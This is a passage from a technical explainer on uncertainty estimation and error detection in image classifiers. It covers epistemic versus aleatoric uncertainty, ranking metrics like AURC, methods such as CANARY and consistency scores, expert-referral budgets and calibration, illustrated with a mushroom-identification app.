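Suppose the mushroom in the last row is poisonous. Both networks are wrong, their disagreement is zero, and the total uncertainty is as low as for an easy picture that they label correctly. No threshold on any of the three numbers can separate the two pictures. Adding more networks doesn't help if they make the same error, and training them on the same photographs and labels makes that more likely. Consistently mislabelled training pictures and the brown-capped lookalikes from the previous section both produce such shared errors.

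Feature density does not depend on disagreement between models, so it can still flag an unfamiliar picture that they all misclassify. It can't flag the brown-capped lookalikes, because their features are typical of the training pictures.

### Digits, blends and clothes

To test whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, researchers need pictures whose kind of uncertainty they already know. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST for this by adding ambiguous digits, such as a shape that could be a 4 or a 9, to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a generative network makes the ambiguous digits by blending the codes of two digits. Networks train on both the clear and the ambiguous digits. The test then adds small pictures of clothes, which the networks have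 never seen.

In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) expect a digit classifier to show low uncertainty of both kinds on clear digits, high aleatoric uncertainty only on ambiguous digits, and high epistemic uncertainty only on images of clothes. Their networks, which store a probability distribution for each weight, kept most of this separation when the researchers cut numerical precision to 4 bits. This reduced memory use by up to seven-eighths, which would matter on a phone.

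In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network's softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. It did not reliably separate digits from clothes, because its values for clothes ranged from low to high. Feature density did separate clothes from digits, but only in the network they had protected against feature collapse, and it could not tell clear digits from ambiguous ones.

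Another experiment tested whether separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps choose which pictures a person should label next. The pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A network trained on pictures chosen for high softmax entropy never got above 50% accuracy, because many of those pictures were ambiguous digits, which teach it little. Choosing pictures with low feature density instead raised accuracy to 70% with 240 labelled pictures.

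These results show that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can differ and that the difference can be useful. But they involve clothes and digits, which look nothing alike, and the difference may be less useful for a dangerous mushroom that looks very much like an edible one.

### The dispute over the two quantities

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped popularize the distinction. In its tests on images far from the training data, epistemic uncertainty rose considerably while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same.

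In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended on the method as well as the image. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. With an ensemble of ten networks, both kinds of uncertainty rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples ten networks from a normal distribution around the weights of a single trained network, almost only epistemic uncertainty rose, and total uncertainty was about five times as high as the ensemble's. In another experiment, they enlarged the training set, which should leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but in three of four tests the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew.

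Wimmer and colleagues also object to the formula itself, arguing that its epistemic part, mutual information, measures conflict more than ignorance. If many networks' probabilities for "poisonous" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a common way to represent complete ignorance, the formula classes 72% of the uncertainty as aleatoric and only 28% as epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum when half the networks are certain of one label and half are certain of the other.

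*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes part of the problem to definitions. Mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove, and average entropy only estimates how much would remain. Both estimates can be highly inaccurate.

If the epistemic and aleatoric parts measured different things, they should rank pictures differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout, on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if they put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, so the networks have trained on fewer of them, but the paper estimates that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

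*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty must correlate, so correlation alone does not show that the estimates are invalid. But a correlation of 0.9 leaves an app little basis for telling one user to take another photograph and another to find an expert.

Two separate signals may work better than one formula. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, an ordinary network's softmax uncertainty and a distance in feature space had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance was the best signal for detecting damaged pictures, but the researchers had tuned it on the same kinds and level of damage used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of damage. Aleatoric uncertainty was also hard to measure. Almost every method's estimates had a rank correlation of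 between 0.37 and 0.46 with disagreement among human annotators.

The epistemic part can also shrink as networks grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 networks into groups and measured the disagreement between the groups' averages. This disagreement fell as the groups got larger, because averages over many networks resemble one another. He then trained ensembles of small digit classifiers and made the networks up to 64 times wider. Disagreement within the ensembles fell on images of both digits and clothes, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts much as an ensemble averages over its members, but says there could be other explanations.

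Despite this collapse, the wider digit networks were slightly better at separating clothes from digits, because that task depends on the order of the scores, not their size. A fixed threshold does depend on their size, so if a developer replaces a small model with a large one and keeps the old threshold for disagreement, the app may refer far fewer pictures. Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one. A similar approach with large pretrained vision models gave mixed results.

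Tests on medical images suggest that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be partly told apart. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, tumour scans and eye photographs in which several experts had outlined the same structures. If the two uncertainties can be separated, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting pictures from another camera or with artificial damage, and the aleatoric estimate should be better at showing where the experts disagree. This was true for most combinations, and ensembles did best. But the separation was incomplete, because the choice of aleatoric method also affected how well the epistemic estimate detected unfamiliar pictures.

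### Calibrating or dividing the epistemic part

Some researchers keep the split and try to make it more useful. *JUCAL* points out that settings such as the learning rate affect how much an ensemble's members disagree, although engineers rarely choose them with disagreement in mind. Its remedy is to adjust the two parts separately, using two constants. If fₘ is the list of logits from member m and f̄ is the average list, the adjusted logits are

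[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁

The constant c₁ makes every member more or less confident, and c₂ moves the members apart or together. The method picks the pair that gives the lowest loss on examples held back from training. Suppose the logit for "edible" minus the logit for "poisonous" is 3 in one network and −1 in another. Their probabilities for "edible" are 0.95 and 0.27, with an average of 0.61. Setting c₂ to 2 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes the gaps to 5 and −3, and the average falls to 0.52. On a picture where both gaps are 3, the average stays at 0.95.

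The tests covered text classification, not images. The method reduced the loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. Five adjusted networks could outperform 50 whose confidence had been corrected with a single constant. The method cannot correct an error that all members share, because c₂ multiplies their disagreement, which is zero in that case.

Toure and Stephens instead divide the epistemic part among the labels. Disagreement between two edible species matters less than disagreement between an edible and a poisonous one, but mutual information can be the same in both cases. Their score for label k is

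Cₖ = variance of pₖ / (2 × average of pₖ)

where the variance and average cover repeated runs. The scores for all labels add up to roughly the mutual information. Dividing by the average keeps rare labels visible. If a label's average probability is 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, however much the runs disagree.

They tested this on 39,970 eye photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, running the model 30 times on each photograph. The aim was to refer photographs that the model might wrongly grade as mild. They measured how many of the serious cases that weren't referred were graded as mild, and combined the results over a range of answer rates. Referring photographs based on the scores for the serious grades reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with using mutual information. The improvement came from identifying which grades were in doubt, which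 can't be done by separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### A better photograph or an expert

*JUCAL* compares the two kinds of uncertainty to consulting several doctors, who may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis or may make contradictory ones. A mushroom identification app could respond differently to each case. If all its networks give uncertain predictions, the app could ask for a photograph of the gills. If they give confident but contradictory predictions, it could send the picture to someone who knows the local species.

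Mistaking one kind of uncertainty for the other can lead an app to respond in the wrong way. If it treats an unknown species as a poor photograph, it will ask for a clearer one, which may only make the networks more confident in a wrong label. An app that makes the opposite mistake will send an expert a photograph taken from above, and the expert can't see the gills either. The safest referral would therefore include extra views whatever the app computes, which makes the distinction less important.

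The distinction matters even less if the user would do the same thing in either case. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting with the decision and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away an edible one. If the chance of poison is 50%, the expected loss is 500 for eating the mushroom and 0.5 for throwing it away. If the chance is 2%, the losses are 20 and 0.98. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.10, but the user should throw the mushroom away in both cases.

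Another photograph or an expert's opinion is useful here only if it could bring the chance that the mushroom is poisonous below about 1 in 1,000. Knowing whether the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can help the user choose between the photograph and the expert, but it isn't a reason to eat the mushroom in the meantime.

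## How many confident errors do the signals catch?

An app can send a doubtful photograph to an expert only if its uncertainty signal flags the photograph. To test a signal, researchers run a classifier on pictures with known labels, rank the predictions by confidence, and check where the errors rank. On ordinary pictures, softmax confidence ranks most errors near the bottom. More elaborate signals have usually done only slightly better, and some errors rank near the top with every signal.

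### Two errors in ten pictures

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets two wrong, the ones it was least and most confident about. Its error rate is 20%. A confidence threshold that withholds only the least confident label leaves one error in nine answers, or 11%. Raising the threshold further withholds correct labels, so the error rate rises to 12.5% with eight answers and 20% with five. A threshold high enough to withhold the other error would withhold all ten labels.

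A plot of these error rates against the answer rate is called a risk-coverage curve, because many papers call the answer rate "coverage". Researchers use several numbers to summarise a ranking:

- AUROC for errors is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.
- AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. For N pictures it is (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N, where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions. Lower is better.
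- Excess AURC is the AURC minus what a perfect ranking would score with the same number of errors.
- AUGRC replaces each error rate with the share of all N pictures that are both answered and wrong, and averages those shares.

For ten pictures with two errors, the position of the errors changes the numbers as follows:

| Ranks of the two errors (1 = most confident) | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
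| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 10 (perfect) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

AUROC and AUGRC are the same in the first two rows, although an error at the top of the ranking is more dangerous. AURC is twice as high in the first row because the top-ranked error accounts for all of the top answer, half of the top two and a third of the top three. AURC is therefore the most sensitive of these measures to confident errors. It also falls when a classifier makes fewer mistakes, so Shin and Kim use excess AURC to compare networks of different accuracy.

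### A baseline that was hard to beat

By 2023 researchers had proposed many replacements for softmax confidence, including extra networks trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues tested such scores on medical images in 2022, without distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts (2023), a benchmark that adds distribution shift and judges the classifier and its score together. Bungert and colleagues combined the two approaches on chest X-rays, skin lesions, cell microscopy and lung nodules. They found that no published score beat softmax confidence across all the conditions. They also described the two earlier studies as broadly agreeing.

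Some replacements did much worse than the baseline, softmax confidence. On microscope images from new batches, softmax confidence had an AURC of 32%, while ConfidNet, one of the networks trained to predict mistakes, had 62%. Another score was the best on skin lesions from one hospital but not on those from a second, so a developer who had tested only at the first hospital would have chosen it.

Averaging softmax confidence over repeated runs with dropout worked best overall, but only by a small margin. It lowered the AURC from 23.1% to 22.1% on chest X-rays from a new source, and from 6.7% to 5.8% on lung nodules without any shift. On damaged microscope images, it did slightly worse than a single run. Bungert and colleagues concluded that systems using these scores were not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

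Steinmetz and colleagues seem to have found something similar under realistic shifts in a larger 2026 medical benchmark. According to the summary in Kalita and Singh's *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), no single score in the benchmark was best in every setting.

### CANARY: how typical is the picture of its label?

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to supplement softmax confidence instead of replacing it. The most systematic attempt is CANARY, published by Shin and Kim in October 2026. It is based on the fact that softmax confidence compresses a long list of features into one number. In a network with 768 features, a picture's features can change slightly in 768 independent directions, but only one of these has much effect on the confidence. Two pictures can therefore have the same confidence even if one has ordinary features for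 its label and the other has strange ones.

Measuring strangeness over all the features mostly repeats what softmax confidence has already captured. Shin and Kim compared distances to the training pictures of the predicted label with distances to training pictures in general. The first kind was much better at finding errors when used alone, by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. Once they combined each distance with softmax confidence, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points. CANARY tries to keep only the part that adds something:

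1. It collects the features of all the training pictures that the network labelled correctly. It finds the 512 directions in which these features vary most and discards them, which leaves 256 numbers per picture in the 768-feature network.
2. For a new picture, it takes the correctly labelled training pictures of the predicted class and measures the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for its label.
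3. It converts the distance into a percentile. If 97% of the correctly labelled validation pictures have a smaller distance, the picture gets a typicality of 0.03. It puts softmax confidence on the same scale.
4. It combines the two percentiles as

S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

where s_m is the percentile for softmax confidence and s_r is the one for typicality. The developer picks the weight w that ranks errors best on ordinary validation pictures, so the method needs no examples of the shift it will meet.

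The weight on confidence determines how much unusual features can lower a picture's score. With a weight of 0.7, a picture with middling confidence (s_m = 0.5) and very unusual features (s_r = 0.01) scores the same as one with middling typicality and confidence at the 9th percentile. With a weight of 0.95, that matching confidence rises to the 41st percentile. The best weight was 0.95 for two of the five main networks, so typicality could change their rankings only a little.

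### What 382 out of 385 means

Shin and Kim tested each of the five networks under 77 conditions. On excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations and was only slightly worse in the other three. None of the 19 other scores they tested was as dependable. One of them, based on the distance to the border between classes, matched or beat softmax confidence in only 53.

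The count says nothing about the size of the gains, and it rests on fewer independent tests than it seems to. Of the 385 combinations, 375 use the same ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. The other ten come from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the collections of hard photographs and of drawings and toys. Averaged over all 77 conditions, the gains were:

| Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Reduction in excess AURC | CANARY's AUROC on ImageNet-A |
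| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.7% | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 1.2% | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7% | 0.71 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 10% | 0.68 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 11% | 0.64 |

Excess AURC is the part of the AURC that a perfect ranking would remove, so CANARY closed 1% to 11% of the gap between softmax confidence and a perfect ranking. On ImageNet-A, a correct label still scored better than a wrong one in only 56% to 71% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

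Of the reported measures, AUGRC comes closest to counting the errors that get through. With ViT-B/16, an average of 98.2 pictures per 1,000 were answered wrongly when ranked by softmax confidence, and 98.0 when ranked by CANARY. With EfficientNet-B4, the average fell from 155.3 to 153.3. No ranking could bring these averages to zero, because every error gets through when the system answers everything, but nearly all the errors that got through with softmax confidence still get through with CANARY.

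CANARY helped most in networks whose softmax confidence was worst at ranking errors. Of two ViT-B/16 versions with different fine-tuning, the one with the weaker softmax ranking gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC under shift, and the other gained 0.08. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit from ordinary validation images before adding the method. This pattern was observed across nine networks and has not been proved.

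The discarding step also seems to matter less than the explanation suggests. When Shin and Kim varied the number of discarded directions from 0 to 512, the combined score for Swin-B, one of the networks with the larger gains, changed by less than 0.001. The gains probably come from the comparison with correctly labelled pictures of the predicted class, with the weight limiting the harm when that comparison is uninformative.

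CANARY takes about 50 millionths of a second per picture and stores 0.6 gigabytes of features for ImageNet's thousand labels. These requirements are small enough to be reasonable for a developer who already uses softmax confidence and has a weak ranking. But Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a wrong label when the picture's features are typical of that label, as with the brown-capped lookalikes.

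### When adding distance makes the ranking worse

A month later, Gogulapati (2026) tried a simpler combination in *ShiftGuard* and got the opposite result. He trained one network on CIFAR-10, and it mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test pictures. Softmax confidence separated these errors from the correct labels with an AUROC of 0.923. The distance from a picture's features to the average features of its predicted class scored 0.822. Combining that distance with softmax confidence and entropy scored 0.881, which is lower than softmax confidence alone.

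The combined score separated errors from correct predictions less well than softmax confidence did, especially among the most confident predictions. The 5,000 predictions with the highest softmax confidence included 8 errors, while the top 5,000 under the combined score included 34. Among the top 9,000, the counts were nearly equal, at 283 for softmax confidence and 286 for the combined score.

Differences in method may explain the conflict with CANARY. Gogulapati measured the distance to a class average, which isn't very informative if a class contains several different-looking groups. He also fitted the weights to predict the probability of an error, using 1,000 pictures with only 76 errors, whereas Shin and Kim chose their weight for its effect on the ranking. More than half of the predictions have similar, very high confidence, so a noisy second signal can easily reorder them. Gogulapati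 suggests this explanation but didn't test it.

His experiment covers one network, one training run and no distribution shift, so it can't show that distance is useless. CANARY's own gains on small pictures are also modest. On CIFAR-100, it raised the average AUROC from 0.7915 to 0.7959 in one network and from 0.7871 to 0.7882 in another. The two papers suggest that a developer should add a distance only after checking that it improves the ranking of high-confidence predictions.

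### Altering the picture slightly

Another method is to alter the picture slightly and check whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh made six copies of each picture: one rotated by two degrees, one brighter, one noisier, one higher in contrast, one blurred, and one compressed as a JPEG. Their consistency score combines the share of copies that keep the label with the average change in confidence.

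On undamaged pictures, the consistency score was worse on average than softmax confidence in every family of networks tested. For standard networks with only the last layer retrained, the AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for softmax confidence, and the extra runs needed to measure consistency made classification 8 to 15 times slower.

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, these networks would have answered about 600 of the 1,000 pictures in each run and got about 15 of them wrong. The share of copies that kept the label did especially poorly at identifying these errors among the 600 answers, with an AUROC of 0.508, where 0.5 is guessing. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, scored 0.773 without running the network on any copies.

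A short piece of mathematics explains why the margin does so well. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the list of changes in the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its length. Recall the raccoon dog with logits of 9 for fox, 4 for badger and 3 for dog. The margin is 5, so the label stays "fox" unless the logits move by at least 5/√2, or about 3.5. Lowering "fox" by 2.5 and raising "badger" by 2.5 is just enough.

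Whether a label flips when an image is altered depends on the margin, which is already known, and on how far the logits move. The size of that movement could add information if it were larger for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. In the experiments it was hardly larger. Among images with similar margins, it separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5.

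Averaging confidence over altered copies worked better than counting disagreements between them. In 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run. In another group of 13 networks, it only matched softmax confidence.

Consistency did help when something had inflated the classifier's confidence. On images with heavy noise, checking whether the label stayed the same after blurring had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, presumably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the error. But the advantage depended on having labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh learned how to combine the signals using images with every other kind of damage, then tested on noisy images, the gain was 0.002.

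The method also detected deliberately altered pictures, as long as the attacker didn't know about it. Under a weak attack, consistency separated altered pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. An attacker who also optimised for stable labels could evade detection, but in one test doing so cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%.

A wrong label can also be stable. On a set of retinal scans, only 8% of the training pictures showed drusen (deposits under the retina), compared with a quarter of the test pictures. One network recognised drusen in 12% of the scans that showed them, and its wrong labels stayed the same under the alterations as often as its correct ones did. Correcting the logits for the difference in proportions raised the average share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53% across all the networks in this part of the study.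 In this case the useful remedy was to fix the classifier, because the uncertainty signal could not separate wrong labels from correct ones.

### One threshold for errors, another for unknown objects

The tests so far mostly measure whether a signal catches wrong labels for objects on the classifier's list. In use, the classifier also receives pictures of objects that are not on the list, and a score that is good at catching wrong labels can be poor at detecting unlisted objects, or the reverse. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) therefore use two scores, each with its own threshold. The system gives a label only if one score indicates that the picture resembles the training data and the other, usually softmax confidence, indicates that the label is right.

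The test mixed known and unknown objects and counted every answer about an unknown object as an error. With an ImageNet network and unknowns very different from the training pictures, the best second score lowered the AURC from 98 to 77 per thousand. It helped less with unknowns that resembled the training pictures, which are the dangerous ones, lowering the AURC only from 241 to 226. Softmax confidence remained a strong choice for anyone limited to one score.

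These gains are also optimistic, because the measure picks the best pair of thresholds for each answer rate with hindsight. In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using one set of unknown objects and then switched to handwritten digits. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of known pictures that get a right answer:

| Signals | Thresholds chosen beforehand | Best thresholds for the digits |
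| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Unknown-object score | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score helped in both columns, but using the ideal threshold helped more. A single unknown-object score with the ideal threshold (30.3) beat both scores with thresholds carried over from other unknown objects (26.0). A developer can't know the ideal threshold without labelled examples of the unknown pictures the system will receive.

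For the harder unknowns, which resemble the training pictures, changing the training had a larger effect than adding a second score. On CIFAR-100, the best second score lowered the AURC from 202 to 196 per thousand. A new training recipe, which combined stronger picture alterations with averaged network weights, lowered it to 173 with softmax confidence alone. Part of that improvement came from accuracy rising from 77% to 82%, but avoiding an error helps a user at least as much as detecting one.

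### Errors in models that match pictures with text

CLIP and similar models turn the picture and a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a husky", into lists of features and choose the label whose phrase is the closest match, so they have no last layer fixed to a particular list of labels. A softmax over the similarities gives a confidence. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reports that text and picture features occupy separate regions of the feature space. The similarity between a phrase and a picture may therefore partly reflect this separation rather than doubt about the label.

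Their remedy compares each new picture with the training pictures. They reduce each training picture's features to 128 numbers and fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each label, much like the feature-density method in the previous section. They then compute how well a new picture fits each label's distribution and convert the results into probabilities with softmax. Finally, they average the probability for CLIP's chosen label with CLIP's own softmax confidence. The method doesn't change CLIP's label or require retraining CLIP.

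They report a measure that answers this section's question directly. They set the threshold so that 95% of right labels pass, and count how many wrong labels pass as well. For the smaller of their two CLIP models:

| Pictures | Errors that pass, softmax confidence | Errors that pass, new score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday labels) | 71% | 55% |
| Food | 63% | 34% |
| Flowers | 61% | 5% |
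| Satellite images | 88% | 16% |
| Textures | 78% | 46% |

These gains are much larger than CANARY's, probably because the new score uses information that CLIP lacks. CLIP labels the satellite images from its general training, while the clouds come from labelled satellite images of the same ten kinds. In effect, the score checks CLIP against a second classifier trained on such images. Someone with that many labelled images could also use them to improve CLIP's labels. The method doesn't need many, though, since ten per label were enough to beat the competing scores on ImageNet.

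The new score lost its advantage on ImageNet-A, where its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for plain softmax confidence. The clouds describe ordinary photographs, so an unusual view of a familiar object can look like an error even when CLIP has labeled it correctly. Even on ordinary ImageNet pictures, a threshold that kept 95% of correct labels also kept more than half of the errors.

### What a fixed referral budget buys

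A deployer usually has a limited number of expert hours, and so a limited number of pictures to refer. Gogulapati's network shows what softmax confidence can do with such a budget under good conditions. The table assumes that the system refers the least confident of the 10,000 test pictures:

| Pictures referred | Errors among them | Errors left in the answers | Error rate of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
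| 0 | 0 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 425 (60%) | 283 | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 610 (86%) | 98 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 665 (94%) | 43 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 700 (99%) | 8 | 0.2% |

Referring the 1,000 pictures with the lowest softmax confidence to experts catches 425 errors, six times the roughly 71 that referring 1,000 at random would have caught. Increasing referrals from 3,000 to 5,000 catches only 35 more. The last eight errors are among the most confident half of all predictions. At that rate, a service giving a million answers this confident would still get about 1,600 wrong.

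Some deployers need to keep the error rate below a limit, however many pictures they have to refer. Gogulapati set thresholds for them using labelled pictures that weren't used in training. With the chosen threshold on softmax confidence, the classifier answered 845 of 1,000 such pictures and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. Because a small sample can look good by luck, he also calculated an upper limit for the true error rate. It was 4.0%, low enough for a 5% target. On the test pictures, the classifier answered 85% and got 2.1% of those wrong.

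With only 250 labelled pictures, the upper limits were looser, and the system had to withhold more labels to meet the same target. Using softmax confidence, it could answer 71% of the test pictures. Using the score that included distance, it could not meet the target at any threshold and would have referred every picture. A small team with few labelled pictures therefore has a practical reason to prefer softmax confidence.

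Both calculations assume that future pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones. If the classifier moves to a new hospital or forest and its error rate rises to 30%, it makes 3,000 errors in 10,000 pictures, and a budget of 1,000 referrals can catch at most a third of them, even with a perfect ranking. Keeping the old threshold removes the cap on referrals, but it catches the new errors only if the classifier's confidence in them falls below that threshold. On the skin lesion subtypes left out of training, for example, Bungert and colleagues measured an AURC of 49% for softmax confidence, about what guessing between two labels would give. A deployer can discover such a problem only by labelling a sample of pictures from the new place, including some that the classifier was sure about.

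## What does calibration fix, and what does it leave?

A developer can use labelled images to check whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, and to correct the confidence if it doesn't. Researchers call this correction recalibration, or just calibration. It takes little effort and usually works well on images like the ones used to fit it. It changes the confidence scores but seldom their ranking, so it does little to separate wrong labels from right ones.

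### Measuring miscalibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = (n₁/N) |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_B/N) |acc_B − conf_B|

Here N is the number of predictions and B is the number of bins. Bin b holds n_b predictions with an average confidence of conf_b, and acc_b is the share of them that are right. If a classifier assigns 100 labels with confidence 0.95 and 80 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.15. If it assigns another 100 with confidence 0.65 and 65 are right, the gap in that bin is zero, and the ECE over all 200 is 0.075.

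The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 predictions at 0.92, all of them right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 45 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.95 reveals a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy in each half. Roschewitz and colleagues add that the ECE is unreliable on small test sets.

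A classifier that gives every image the same confidence, like the constant 0.90 in the first section, can also have a low ECE. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. In its simplest form, this score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It improves when confidence matches accuracy, and also when right and wrong labels get different confidences.

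### Three repairs

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. In the toy classifier from the first section, multiplying the scores by 3.3 raised the confidence in "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.98, and a temperature of 3.3 would bring it back to 0.69. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out images, which are labelled images the network didn't train on. Training images are unsuitable because a large network classifies almost all of them correctly, so it hardly looks overconfident on them.

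Platt scaling is an older method for two labels. It turns a score s into a probability using two fitted constants:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

The constant a stretches or shrinks the scores, as a temperature does, and b shifts them all in one direction. This shift can move a score across the 0.5 threshold and change the predicted label, which temperature scaling never does.

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a formula. It replaces each confidence with the classifier's accuracy on held-out images with similar confidence, but never lets the result fall as confidence rises. Suppose three equal groups of labels have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are right 75%, 71% and 90% of the time. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so the method pools them and gives both a confidence of 0.73.

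| Method | What the developer fits | Held-out labelled images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few hundred can be enough |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | About the same |
| Isotonic regression | A whole staircase | More, because each step needs its own images |

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fitted temperatures for satellite-image classifiers on 400 images each. A more flexible method can do better with more data. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the newer, underconfident networks, from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of an older network from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression did better still. But temperature scaling was more reliable on four medical collections. Lack of data could explain this for breast ultrasound, which had 780 images, but not for retinal scans,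 which had more than 109,000, so a developer has to try the methods on their own images.

### What happens to the 20 wrong labels

Suppose a mushroom classifier with two labels, "edible" and "poisonous", labels 100 photos with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 right. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers these confidences to 0.80, and the ECE for these predictions drops from 0.15 to zero. The 20 wrong labels still have the same confidence as the 80 right ones.

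Recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.16. A classifier that gave right labels a confidence of 1 and wrong labels a confidence of 0 would score zero, so most of the error remains even though the classifier is now perfectly calibrated on these images.

Calibration can still change what the app does with these 100 labels. If the app accepts labels with a probability of 0.9 or above, it accepted all 100 before calibration and refers all 100 to an expert afterwards. This catches the 20 errors but also gives the expert 80 correct labels to check. Raising the threshold to 0.96 without calibration would have done the same. But calibration also gives the developer probabilities accurate enough to set the threshold by Chow's rule.

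With two labels, temperature scaling can't change the ranking of any set of images. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits, so an image with a larger gap has a higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more labels, the top label still never changes, but two images can swap places:

| Image | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability at T = 2 |
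| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60, 0.40, almost 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Image B drops further because it has two serious rivals to the top label, and a higher temperature strengthens both.

Temperature scaling can change the order of predictions ranked by confidence, but this makes little difference in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) but left the ranking of errors almost unchanged. Averaging five networks improved the ranking most, because the average draws on information that a single network's softmax output lacks. Some other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence, which erases any order within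 the bin. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which adjusting each label's logits separately made the ranking worse.

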